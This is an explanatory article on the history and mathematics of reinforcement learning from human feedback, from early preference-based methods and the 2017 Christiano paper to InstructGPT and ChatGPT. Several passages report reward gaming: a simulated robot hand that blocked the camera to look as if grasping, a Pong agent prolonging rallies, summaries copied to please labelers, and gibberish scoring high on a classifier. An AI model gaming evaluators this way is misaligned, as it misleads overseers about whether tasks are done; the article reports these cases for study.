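# Tracing reinforcement learning from human feedback from research papers into chat products

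## What is RLHF, and what would show that a paper led to a product?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI model to produce outputs that people prefer. People compare pairs of outputs, a second model learns to predict their choices, and an algorithm adjusts the first model until its outputs score well on those predictions. The method suits goals that most people can recognise but nobody can write as a formula, such as a good summary or a convincing backflip. In 2017 researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind applied it to Atari games and simulated robots. OpenAI and others later applied it to language models, and OpenAI named RLHF as the training method for ChatGPT when it released the product in November 2022.

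That account goes directly from a research paper to one of the most widely used products in computing. How much of it can be supported depends on what "led to" means and on records that vary greatly in quality: citations, code, patents, careers, company reports and participants' recollections.

### The three-step pipeline

The starting point is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next piece of text. It has absorbed a great deal of information but has no particular tendency to answer questions. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, gives an example. Prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplies George W. Bush and then rambles on through the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and a calendar fact about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that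 the Allen Institute for AI built from a Llama 3.1 base, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. (RLHF alone does not account for the difference. Tülu 3 went through several kinds of further training.)

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method that most later accounts treat as standard. OpenAI used it to turn its base model GPT-3 into a family of instruction-following models called InstructGPT, with about 40 contractors supplying the human data.

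Supervised fine-tuning comes first. The contractors wrote example answers, called demonstrations, for about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.

The next step is to train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number estimating how much people would like that answer. The contractors provided the training data by ranking between four and nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts. Ranking four answers yields six pairwise comparisons and ranking nine yields 36, so a fairly small amount of human work produces a lot of data.

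The last step is reinforcement learning. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels. A KL penalty lowers the reward as the policy drifts from the fine-tuned starting model, which makes the policy less likely to learn answers that score well only because of errors in the reward model. Developers can then collect comparisons of the improved policy's answers and repeat the last two steps.

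Researchers use a reward model because it would take people too long to grade everything the system does. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, the paper on games and robots, that reinforcement learning can need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, far more than a person could grade. With their reward model, people judged less than 1% of the system's interactions with its environment, and the model supplied the feedback for the rest.

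The link between comparisons and scores is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers A to B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If each strength is written as an exponential, p = e^r, the formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Suppose the reward model gives answer A a score of 1.2 and answer B a score of 0.2. The difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time. Scores of 101.2 and 100.2 would give the same prediction, because only the difference matters. Christiano and colleagues note that chess's Elo ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings estimating the chance that one beats the other.

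Training adjusts the reward model's scores to fit the labelers' choices. The penalty for each comparison is −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected one). If the labeler picks A in the example, the penalty is about 0.31. If the labeler picks B, it is about 1.31, and the training algorithm pushes the two scores towards each other. The 2017 team fitted their reward model this way to clips of one or two seconds, adding up the predicted reward over each clip. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which would lower the 73% above to about 71%. That was reasonable, since trained labelers in the InstructGPT project agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons. A reward model therefore learns a noisy average of opinions.

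### What the name covers

People use "RLHF" in at least two senses. The narrow sense is reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human judgements, which is the pipeline just described. The broad sense is any training that uses human ratings, comparisons or corrections, with or without reinforcement learning. From here on, "RLHF" has only the narrow meaning, and "training on human feedback" has the broad one.

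The literature does not clearly separate the two. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) treat RLHF as a broad category with ten types of feedback, including corrections, advice about actions and natural language, and they acknowledge that researchers disagree on the definitions. They also observe that the 2017 paper now usually cited for RLHF used the term preference-based reinforcement learning. The name RLHF came later, so a search for it would miss that paper. Lambert adds that in everyday use the term now covers several overlapping techniques, some of which fit a model directly to human comparisons without training a separate reward model.

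Some attributions depend entirely on whether RLHF is defined widely or narrowly. FeedME, for instance, was OpenAI's name for supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and on model answers that labelers gave the top rating. It counts as RLHF in the wide sense because human ratings steer the model, and some researchers would even call imitation of top-rated outputs a form of reinforcement learning. But it doesn't count in the narrow sense, because it involves no optimisation against a reward model. Someone who credits the 2017 paper with a FeedME model credits it with the general idea of asking people what they like, which is much older. The narrow sense is preferable here because it sets a stricter standard for attribution.

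### Three claims inside "led to"

The sentence "RLHF research led to ChatGPT" combines three claims. Descent is the claim that the product's training method was taken or developed from a given piece of research. Contribution is the claim that the method made the product better than another available method would have. Counterfactual credit is a claim about how much later, or how differently, the practice would have arrived if nobody had done the research.

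Excellent evidence of where a method came from may not show whether the method contributed anything. Ouyang and colleagues write that their methodology follows two earlier papers, by Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020), which applied it to continuing text in a given style and to summarization. This is about as direct as evidence of descent gets, but the statement would be equally true if the method had turned out to be useless.

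Measuring what reinforcement learning contributed to a model requires a suitable baseline. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, but GPT-3 had received no assistant training, so that figure also includes the effect of the demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning. Against a model that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time, a gap of roughly one point on the Bradley–Terry scale. This is a better measure of what the later steps added. However, InstructGPT was also trained on additional human rankings, and the comparison doesn't show how much the supervised model would have improved if labelers had spent the same hours writing more demonstrations. Nor does a result about InstructGPT establish the same for ChatGPT without further evidence.

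A high win rate also doesn't show whether the method would have been developed without the paper. Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as work that Akrour and colleagues published in 2012 and 2014, and they describe their main contribution as scaling it up to deep reinforcement learning. Without their paper, another group might have scaled up the published idea a year later, or nobody might have tried for a decade. The relevant evidence is about who else was working on the problem, how close they were, and what held them back.

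A paper can even deserve counterfactual credit for a product that doesn't descend from it. For example, a company might decide, because of a paper, that hiring labelers is worth the money, but its engineers might then choose a different algorithm. The paper would have changed what happened without contributing any part of the method.

### Testing a claim about a single case

Nobody can rerun the years from 2017 to 2022 without the paper to see whether ChatGPT would still have appeared. Political scientists face the same difficulty with wars and revolutions. One of their responses is process tracing, which tests a causal account of a single case by asking what records should exist if each rival account were true. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) defines it as the systematic examination of diagnostic evidence in light of the investigator's hypotheses. According to the abstract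 of an article by James Mahoney, reproduced on the evaluation methods website BetterEvaluation, such tests can help establish that an earlier event took place, that a later event took place, and that the earlier was a cause of the later. For RLHF and ChatGPT, only the third is hard to establish.

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera proposed the usual set of tests. His *Guide to critical thinking, research, data and theory* sorts predictions by certainty and uniqueness. A prediction is certain if the predicted record must exist when the explanation is true. It is unique if no other known explanation predicts the same record. Combining these two properties gives four kinds of test.

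A straw in the wind is evidence that has little of either quality, so it shifts belief only slightly. Finding the Bradley–Terry penalty in a product's training code would be a straw in the wind suggesting that the product descends from the 2017 paper, because the formula is old enough that any engineer could have taken it from somewhere else.

A hoop test is high on certainty and low on uniqueness, so failing it damages a hypothesis but passing it proves little. Van Evera's example is whether the accused was in town on the day of the murder. For a product to descend from a paper, its developers must have been able to learn of the paper's method before they settled on their own.

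Smoking-gun evidence, by contrast, strongly supports the claim that a paper led to a product, but failing to find it weakens the claim only slightly. An odd bug that appeared in both the paper's code and the product's code would qualify, because people working independently hardly ever make the same unusual mistake.

A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates its rivals. A complete, dated archive of the development team's decisions would provide one if it showed whether the team started from the paper's method or from something else. Companies seldom release such archives. Collier notes that single tests this strong are rare in social science, and that investigators usually get the same effect by combining weaker ones.

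These labels depend on background assumptions as much as on the evidence itself. Collier's example is the surgical knife found with a dead horse trainer in the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze". The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure the horse if it would be extraordinarily odd for a trainer to carry one, but only a straw in the wind if it would be unusual. Similarly, a design choice that appears in both a paper and a product proves less if many other people were making the same choice at the time.

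### Putting numbers on the tests

Van Evera's tests sound absolute, and later methodologists have softened them. Bennett (2014), in *Process Tracing with Bayes*, withdraws his earlier language of "necessary" and "sufficient" evidence, arguing that no record ever makes an explanation completely certain or impossible. The strength of the evidence depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of finding the record if the explanation is true divided by the probability of finding it if the explanation is false. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the updated odds. In Bennett's illustration, an explanation starts with a 40% probability, and the evidence has a 20% chance of turning up if the explanation is true and a 5% chance if it is false. Finding the evidence raises the probability to 73%, while searching and not finding it lowers the probability only to 36%, as expected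 of a smoking-gun test.

Here is the same arithmetic for a question of descent, with invented numbers. Start at even odds that a product's training method descends from a certain paper. The developers' technical report cites the paper. Suppose a citation would appear with probability 0.9 if descent is true and 0.6 if it is false, since authors routinely cite well-known work that they did not build on. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, and belief moves from 50% to 60%. That is a small reward for a piece of evidence that people often treat as settling the matter. (A missing citation would have told us more, taking belief down to 20%, so on these numbers the citation works as a mild hoop test.)

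One of the product's builders might then state outright that the team took its method from the paper. If the probability of such a statement is 0.8 when descent is true and 0.02 when it is false, the ratio is 40, which raises the odds from 1.5 to 60 and belief in descent to about 98%. This result depends far more on the 0.02 than on the 0.8. For a secretive company, the 0.8 might drop to 0.2, and belief would still reach about 94%.

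The calculation assumes that the two records are independent, meaning that once we know whether descent is true, finding one record doesn't change the chance of finding the other. This is often false, since the builder who makes the statement may also have written the citation. In this example the error would be small, because the statement alone raises the probability from 50% to nearly 98%. The error grows quickly when strong records repeat one another. Two independent statements, each with a ratio of 40, would have a combined ratio of 1,600. But a company blog post and an interview in which an employee paraphrases it are much closer to one statement, and should be counted as one.

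Methodologists disagree about whether to write such numbers down. Bennett reports that some consider explicit probabilities impractical and falsely precise, while others reply that researchers make the same assumptions anyway and might as well show them. In 2014 he knew of no full-scale study that had done it. For questions of technical ancestry, the second number in each pair is probably the most useful, because it estimates how often the same record would turn up if the paper had not led to the product. That question is easy to forget when checking whether a record fits the story that it did.

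The arithmetic also allows only two possibilities, that a paper influenced a product or that it did not, and it would mislead anyone who treated two papers as competing explanations. Bennett's example of explanations that do not exclude one another is a sneeze, which can come from a cold, an allergy, bright light or several of these together. A training method can likewise draw on several papers. Its engineers may have taken the reward model from one paper and the idea of training on demonstrations first from another, and proof that they used the first paper would not be evidence against the second.

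## What did the 2017 paper add to what was already known?

Researchers had trained machines on human judgements for years before Christiano and colleagues posted their paper in June 2017. The branch that used comparisons was already called preference-based reinforcement learning, and Wirth and Fürnkranz had reviewed it in 2013 in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning: A Preliminary Survey*. Wirth, Akrour and colleagues (2017) reviewed it at greater length in *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, which they submitted in December 2016, six months before the Christiano paper appeared.

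### Praise and scolding

*Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009) describes TAMER, short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", a system from the University of Texas at Austin. A person watches a program act and signals approval or disapproval, and the computer turns each signal into a number. Some earlier systems fed such numbers into a standard reinforcement learning algorithm as if they were points in a game, but TAMER trains a predictor on them instead. H(s, a) is the person's response to action a in situation s, and Ĥ(s, a) is the software's estimate of it. After each signal, the software moves its estimate slightly towards the signal, then takes the action with the highest Ĥ. If the trainer gives no signal, the estimate stays the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention or left satisfied.

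This predictor closely resembles a reward model. It learns from human judgements by ordinary supervised learning, and it keeps working after the person leaves. But TAMER doesn't look ahead. Most reinforcement learning maximises a sum of future rewards, whereas TAMER takes whatever action should win the most approval now. Knox and Stone reason that an attentive trainer has already thought about an action's long-term effects before judging it. That makes learning fast, as long as someone can follow the action in real time and knows which moves will pay off later. TAMER also used ratings of single actions where later RLHF used comparisons, and its first experiments used a linear model. Even the name was nearly in place: another TAMER paper, by Knox, Setapen and Stone, has the title *Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback in Mountain Car*. (Mountain car is a toy problem in which an underpowered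 car must rock its way out of a valley.)

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), which introduced COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), questioned TAMER's assumption that people judge an action on its merits. The researchers recruited people online to train a virtual dog, whose behavior was scripted, to reach a goal without crossing forbidden squares. In the first two episodes, the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the participant's group. In the third, every dog took the same passable route, which avoided the forbidden squares but wasn't the shortest. Participants rated each step from −50 to 50. Those who had seen a bad dog gave the first step of the third episode 9.8 on average, while those who had seen a passable or a good dog gave it −18.3 and −10.8, so ratings of the same move depended on how the dog had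 behaved before.

Reinforcement learning already had a quantity that behaves this way, the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Q(s, a) is the total reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and then carries on as usual. V(s) is what it can expect from its usual behaviour in s. Suppose three actions lead to total rewards of 1, 2 and 3. While the agent nearly always picks the worst, V is about 1 and the middle action has an advantage of +1. Once it nearly always picks the best, V is about 3 and the middle action's advantage is −1. COACH treats the person's signal f as an estimate of the advantage and puts it straight into the policy update:

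change in the policy's parameters = α · f · ∇ log π(a | s),

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s, and α is a small step size. Praise makes the action more likely and scolding makes it less likely. A second program, the critic, would normally estimate the advantage, and here the person does its job. MacGlashan and colleagues used COACH to teach five behaviours to a TurtleBot, a small robot that made a decision every 33 milliseconds. The "convergent" in the name has held up less well. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found that COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback follows the advantage.

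PPO, the algorithm in the later language-model pipeline, also makes actions with a positive advantage more likely, but it calculates the advantage from the reward model's scores. COACH has no reward model, so it learns only while someone is giving feedback. Christiano and colleagues judged learning this way infeasible for Atari games, where an agent needs thousands of hours of play. COACH appeared only five months before their paper, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* adapted it for deep networks in 2019.

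### Rankings

The earlier method most similar to the 2017 one came from a group at Université Paris-Sud interested in robot swarms. Nobody could write a reward function for a single robot, because the goal concerned the whole swarm, and nobody could demonstrate the right behaviour either. But an expert could watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) built on a loop from their earlier work, in which the robot demonstrates a behaviour, the expert ranks it against the best so far, and the software updates its model of the expert's preferences and chooses what to show next.

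The model scores an attempt as w · u, where u lists the fraction of time the robot spent in each of its typical situations and w holds a learned weight for each. Fitting penalises any shortfall from a 1-point lead for the preferred attempt, which has much the same effect as the Bradley–Terry penalty. A robot that spends 60% of its time in a situation with weight 2 and 40% in one with weight −1 scores 0.8, which is also its average reward if each moment earns the weight of its situation. So the Paris group was in effect already learning a reward function from comparisons, but with a list of weights instead of the 2017 paper's neural network.

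APRIL also chose which attempts to have the expert rank, favouring those with the largest expected gain once ranked. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for a competent policy on mountain car and on a simulated cancer treatment problem, though both problems were small. Christiano and colleagues describe the Paris experiments as covering small discrete tasks and continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, using hand-coded features. The description of the features is slightly unfair to APRIL, whose design for robot swarms builds its list of situations automatically by clustering sensor readings.

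The basic design of RLHF in the narrow sense was in print by 2016, after other groups had worked on different parts of the problem. Fürnkranz and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combined preference learning with an existing method that tries out actions in simulation. In their proof of concept, they computed the preferences from scores for the simulated runs, so they didn't test whether real people could supply them. Aaron Wilson, Alan Fern and Prasad Tadepalli proposed in 2012 to ask people about short stretches of behaviour instead of whole attempts, but they also simulated the human answers in their experiments. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, estimated a reward function from pairwise comparisons and optimised it with an algorithm that needs no model of how the world responds to actions. Earlier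 methods for continuous control had needed such a model.

### How the 2017 system worked

Christiano and colleagues ran three processes at once. In the first, the policy acted in its game or simulator, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it to raise the reward predicted by a reward model. The second took short clips of the policy's behaviour and sent them in pairs to a person, who could choose either clip, call a tie or answer "can't tell". A tie counted as half a vote for each clip, and the software discarded the "can't tell" answers. The third process refitted the reward model as new answers arrived.

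Both the policy and the reward model were neural networks. For Atari, the reward model took the raw pixels of four successive frames as input, so nobody had to specify which objects mattered. The researchers hid the score and the signals that mark a lost life or the end of a game, because the agent could have learned the goal from those without human feedback.

To choose which pairs to ask people to compare, the researchers usually trained three reward models on different random samples of people's answers. The software drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and kept those on which the three models disagreed most. This method resembled an earlier one by Christian Daniel and colleagues. It had mixed results, and some tasks went better when the researchers chose pairs at random.

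The 2017 paper used two existing reinforcement learning algorithms, advantage actor-critic (A2C) for Atari and trust region policy optimization (TRPO) for the robots. The team preferred policy-gradient methods like these because the reward model kept changing while the policy trained against it. The method did not include PPO, a KL penalty for drifting from a starting model, or initial training to imitate human demonstrations, all of which are part of the later InstructGPT pipeline. The policy began with random behaviour, so a KL penalty would have had no useful starting model to keep it close to.

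### Results against the true reward

The benchmark tasks came with reward functions that were hidden from the agent, so the researchers could compare their agents with agents trained on the true reward. They could also measure how much human error reduced performance by replacing the person with a program that always chose the clip with more true reward.

On eight simulated robot tasks, training on 700 comparisons nearly matched training on the true reward. With 1,400 comparisons answered by a program, the method did slightly better than the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit to behaviour that usually leads to success later. Human answers ranged from half as efficient as the program's to equally efficient. They were better than the program's on a task with a four-legged robot called Ant, apparently because the instructions told people to prefer a robot that stood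 upright.

The seven Atari games were harder. People gave 5,500 comparisons per game, and on most games their answers worked about as well as the same number from the program or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer program answers. With the program answering, BeamRider and Pong came close to ordinary reinforcement learning after 3,300 comparisons, while Space Invaders and Breakout never caught up. With people answering, the agent failed to clear the first level of Qbert. In the driving game Enduro, the human-trained agent beat A3C, the ordinary reinforcement learning baseline, because random exploration rarely leads to passing another car and people rewarded any progress towards doing so. *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's announcement by Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), is blunter than the paper and reports that the system "failed to work at all" on games like Qbert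 and Breakout.

Each human result comes from a single run, while the curves for the program average three or five runs. One of the authors also supplied the answers for two robot tasks because time was short. On the benchmarks, the contractors were partly applying rules that the researchers had written down in English. For Hopper, a one-legged robot, the first priority was movement to the right, and height was the tie-breaker.

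The backflip was a better test of the method's purpose because it had no benchmark reward. Hopper learned to flip, land upright and repeat after about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the simulated robot gathered about 70 hours of experience in that time. Staff also spent two hours writing a reward function for backflips by hand, and found the result "a lot less elegant". The same approach taught a two-legged simulated robot to run on one leg after 800 comparisons, and an agent in Enduro to stay level with other cars after about 1,300. The researchers gave the feedback for all three behaviours themselves and presented the results as videos, which show what the method could do but don't measure how reliably it did it.

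Two of the failures matter for what came later. When the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up the same rally indefinitely. The researchers addressed this by continuing to ask people about the policy's newest behaviour. In the other failure, described in OpenAI's post, a robot that should have grasped an object put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only looked as if it was grasping. More comparisons wouldn't have helped because the evaluators were fooled, so the researchers added thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

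### What was new

The 2017 paper credits the Paris group with the basic approach and says that its way of asking for preferences closely follows Wilson's. OpenAI's post also says that others had explored human feedback before. These acknowledgments are good evidence that the ideas were not new, since researchers seldom understate their own originality, but weaker evidence that the team got the ideas from the earlier work. "Follows the same basic approach" could mean that the team started from the Paris papers or that it found them while writing up.

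The 2017 paper was new in combining deep networks with real human answers at a cost that made large problems practical. In the Atari experiments, people compared 5,500 pairs of clips, with 25 time steps per clip, so they saw at most 275,000 of the 50 million steps in a training run, or 0.55% of the agent's behaviour. (DeepMind's post gives a figure of around 0.1%.) An Atari run cost about $25 in computing and 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so even free labels would have cut the total by only a little more than half.

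Using short clips also helped. The Paris group had asked experts to rank whole attempts, while Christiano and colleagues asked people to compare clips and collected roughly a hundred times as many comparisons for less than ten times the human time. They also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. Comparison may also avoid some of the trouble in the virtual dog experiment, since someone choosing between two clips doesn't have to decide how good the agent should be at that point.

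"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" can reasonably be credited with the first evidence that reinforcement learning from human feedback could be scaled up economically. It didn't test the method on text, so it doesn't show that the method would help there.

### Who wrote it, and why

Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, and Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg at DeepMind. The conference version of the paper lists Tom Brown under Google Brain, with a note that he did the work while at OpenAI. Half the authors thus did the work at the company that later released ChatGPT, which easily satisfies one condition for descent, that the product's developers could have known the method. (What the authors did afterwards bears on other companies' products.)

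The paper gives a practical reason and a safety reason for the research. The practical reason is that many useful tasks have no reward function that anyone can write down, which limits what deep reinforcement learning can do. The safety reason is that a hand-written reward that only roughly captures a goal can produce behaviour that scores well without satisfying anyone. The paper connects this problem to worries about AI systems whose objectives don't match human values. The companies' announcements put safety first. OpenAI said that removing the need for people to write goal functions was a step towards safe AI, presented the research as typical of its safety team's work, and invited readers to join. DeepMind described the research as the first result of a collaboration on technical AI safety.

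These statements are good evidence of why the researchers did this work, because they date from June 2017, more than five years before ChatGPT, and nobody wrote them to claim credit for its success. But the underlying mechanism did not come from safety research. Knox and Stone wanted people without programming skills to be able to teach machines, and the Paris group wanted to control robot swarms.

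### The starting point decides who gets credit

Two American studies of the 1960s had the same difficulty tracing technologies back to the research behind them. *Project HINDSIGHT* (1969), from the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, examined 20 weapons and other military systems and identified 710 research events behind them, each consisting of a new idea and the work that tested it. The teams counted only contributions made after the Second World War. They found that 61% of the events had aimed at the needs of a specific system, and that the greatest benefit had come from technology research by people who knew the engineers' problems. Very few of the events were basic science done for its own sake.

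The National Science Foundation's *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) was a response to Hindsight's preliminary findings. It traced five innovations, including the video tape recorder, the electron microscope and the contraceptive pill, and followed some lines of work back to the 1850s. About 70% of its events were "non-mission" research, done without regard to any application. TRACES concluded that all five innovations originated in such research.

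Part of the disagreement comes from when the count starts. In Hindsight, basic research directed at a particular problem took about nine years to reach a weapon system, while some undirected research took 20 years or more, so a count that begins in 1945 will miss much of the undirected research. Similarly, in the TRACES data, 70% of the non-mission events happened at least 20 years before the innovation, compared with 38% of the mission-oriented ones. A 20-year limit would have removed most of the evidence for basic research and left most of the evidence for applied work.

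The dates don't explain everything. Hindsight studied improvements to existing weapons, while TRACES studied new civilian inventions. They also sorted research into different categories, and the National Science Foundation had an obvious interest in showing that basic research produces useful results. Hindsight warned readers against concluding that fundamental science had no value. It argued that someone ignorant of wave mechanics or the theory of electrons in solids probably could not have invented the transistor.

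A history of ChatGPT that starts in 2017 has the same bias. Its first event is a paper from two AI companies with a safety motive, so safety research will look like the source of the feedback method. A history that starts in 2009 opens with university projects on teachable agents and robot swarms. Starting in 2017 is reasonable for assessing counterfactual credit, meaning what the paper changed given everything already in print. Starting there to trace the method's descent needs a justification, and whoever does so should apply the same cut-off to ChatGPT's other ingredients. Otherwise the history will trace the base model back through decades of work on neural networks but the feedback method to a single paper.

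## How did the method get from games to language models?

*Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (Christiano, 2023) gives the fullest account of the next three years. Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 paper, wrote this post in January 2023 to answer critics who thought RLHF research had done more harm than good. It includes a short history of the work from 2015 to the start of 2021.

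Christiano first wrote about the idea in 2015. Before 2017, most of the machine learning researchers he spoke to thought that training AI on expensive human evaluations was impractical. He considered using only artificial feedback in the 2017 experiments, but Dario Amodei, then his manager at OpenAI, argued for using real people. When the experiments worked, Christiano planned to finish a version with language models in the first half of 2018.

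The first attempt to apply the method to language was a prototype that Alec Radford, later the lead author of OpenAI's GPT-2 paper, helped Christiano build in mid-2017. It used LSTMs, an older type of neural network that reads text in order and keeps a running memory of it, and it didn't look promising enough to scale up.

Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time. He wanted to start with RLHF and move on to debate, a proposed training method in which AI systems argue and a person judges. He was more convinced than Christiano that language was the right domain for this work. In 2018 Irving started a larger team, which had to build much of its own infrastructure because other OpenAI researchers were still developing GPT-2. The team finished its first RLHF project in 2019. Irving later left for DeepMind, and Christiano took over. The team then refined the method in a second paper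 until it seemed ready for products, and some members began applying it to them. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021, and Jan Leike, who had also co-written the 2017 paper, took over the team.

Christiano says the original schedule was too optimistic by a factor of about 2.5. The public dates roughly agree, since work expected to take up to a year from mid-2017 produced its first paper after 27 months. Christiano doesn't explain in the post why the prototype failed, but the obvious difference in 2019 was the base model. GPT-2 was a transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, and it could already write fluent paragraphs. If that was the reason, the 2017 method couldn't work on text until separate research had produced a better language model.

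### Happy endings and copied summaries

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) on four tasks. Two involved continuing an excerpt from a book, one cheerfully and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were summarizing news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and summarizing Reddit posts that included the poster's own summary after "TL;DR" (too long; didn't read).

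Labelers from the data company Scale AI read each prompt and picked the best of four outputs, which spread the cost of reading the prompt over more options. The reward model therefore needed a version of the Bradley–Terry formula for more than two items:

P(output b wins) = e^(r_b) / (e^(r_1) + e^(r_2) + e^(r_3) + e^(r_4)).

If one output scores 1 and the other three score 0, the formula gives the first about a 48% chance of winning. With two outputs, it reduces to the earlier formula. The reward model began as a copy of the language model with a new final layer that produced a score, because judging text requires some understanding of it. PPO then trained the policy on two million sampled outputs.

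On the style tasks, labelers preferred the model trained on 5,000 human choices to the original 88% of the time for cheerfulness and 86% for description. Using 20,000 choices gave no clear improvement. The researchers also trained a model to score highly on a positive-sentiment classifier built from Amazon reviews. The model trained on human choices beat that model 77% of the time, so the choices captured something the classifier missed.

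The summarization results were harder to interpret. Labelers preferred the summaries from a model trained on 60,000 choices to human-written ones 96% of the time on Reddit and 84% on news. Ziegler and colleagues found these figures worrying, with good reason. The model mostly copied, lifting whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Its skill lay in choosing which sentences to copy, for example by skipping a greeting at the top of a post. Copying the first three sentences, which takes no machine learning, beat the model by 55% to 45% on Reddit and 60% to 40% on news.

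The labelers were told to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and copied sentences are usually true. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each dataset, they judged 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, against 8 and 19 for a model trained to imitate human-written summaries. Copying is also easy to check for, so a labeler who looked mainly for that could work fast. The policy learned what the labelers rewarded, which differed from what the researchers wanted. The researchers agreed with the labelers on fewer than half of the four-way choices they examined, compared with about 60% agreement among themselves and 25% for random guesses.

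They put much of the blame on online data collection, in which labelers judge the policy's newest outputs while it is still training. This seemed to help with summaries. On Reddit, labelers preferred the resulting policy 64% to 36% over one trained on labels collected in advance. But labelers had to answer quickly, and by the time Scale identified a poor labeler, some of that person's choices had already been used to train the reward model.

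A coding error showed how effective the optimisation could be. It reversed the sign of the reward, but training still favoured natural language. Labelers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep during the run and found out after training had finished.

### The penalty for drifting

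That pull towards natural language came from the KL penalty. Without it, the policy in the automatic sentiment experiment answered every prompt with strings such as "Love this ride instantly". The classifier rated this gibberish 99.97% likely to be positive. Over-optimisation can also produce fluent text. *Compendium of problems with RLHF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, retells Christiano's story of an OpenAI model trained for positive sentiment that turned every prompt into a description of a wedding party. The anecdote is second-hand, but it is a plausible, milder case of the same problem.

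KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Let π(y|x) be the probability that the policy answers prompt x with text y, and let π_ref(y|x) be the same probability for the starting model. The divergence is an average over the policy's own answers:

KL(π, π_ref) = average of log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

The researchers want a high average reward and little drift, so they maximise

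average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π_ref),

where β sets the price of drifting. Both terms are averages over the same answers, so they can go inside one average. Each answer then earns a penalised reward of

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)].

Suppose the reward model scores an answer 2.0, the log ratio is 5 and β is 0.1, the value Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries. A log ratio of 5 means the policy is about 148 times as likely as the starting model to write that answer. The penalised reward is 2.0 − 0.1 × 5 = 1.5. A second answer with a reward of 1.7 and a log ratio of 1 would have a penalised reward of 1.6, so training would favour it over the first.

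Gibberish scores badly under this rule because log ratios add up over a text. A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or word fragment. Suppose a nonsense continuation has 24 tokens, and the policy is 50 times as likely as the starting model to choose each one. The total log ratio is then about 94. The penalty is a tenth of that, so even a reward of 8 becomes 8 − 9.4 = −1.4.

The best possible policy under this objective has a simple form, which Lambert derives in full. The penalised reward can be rewritten as −β · log [π / (π_ref · e^(r/β))]. Dividing π_ref · e^(r/β) by its total over all answers, Z, makes it a probability distribution, π*. The whole objective becomes

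β · log Z − β · KL(π, π*).

A divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best policy is π* itself:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z.

RLHF with a KL penalty thus aims to reweight the answers the starting model would already give. At β = 0.1, if two answers were equally likely at first and one scores 0.3 higher, it should end up about 20 times as likely as the other (e^3). An answer the starting model would practically never write stays rare unless its score is enormous. In practice, PPO only approaches this optimum. In the automatic sentiment experiment, Ziegler and colleagues found a significant gap from the optimum after two million samples, though longer training mostly closed it.

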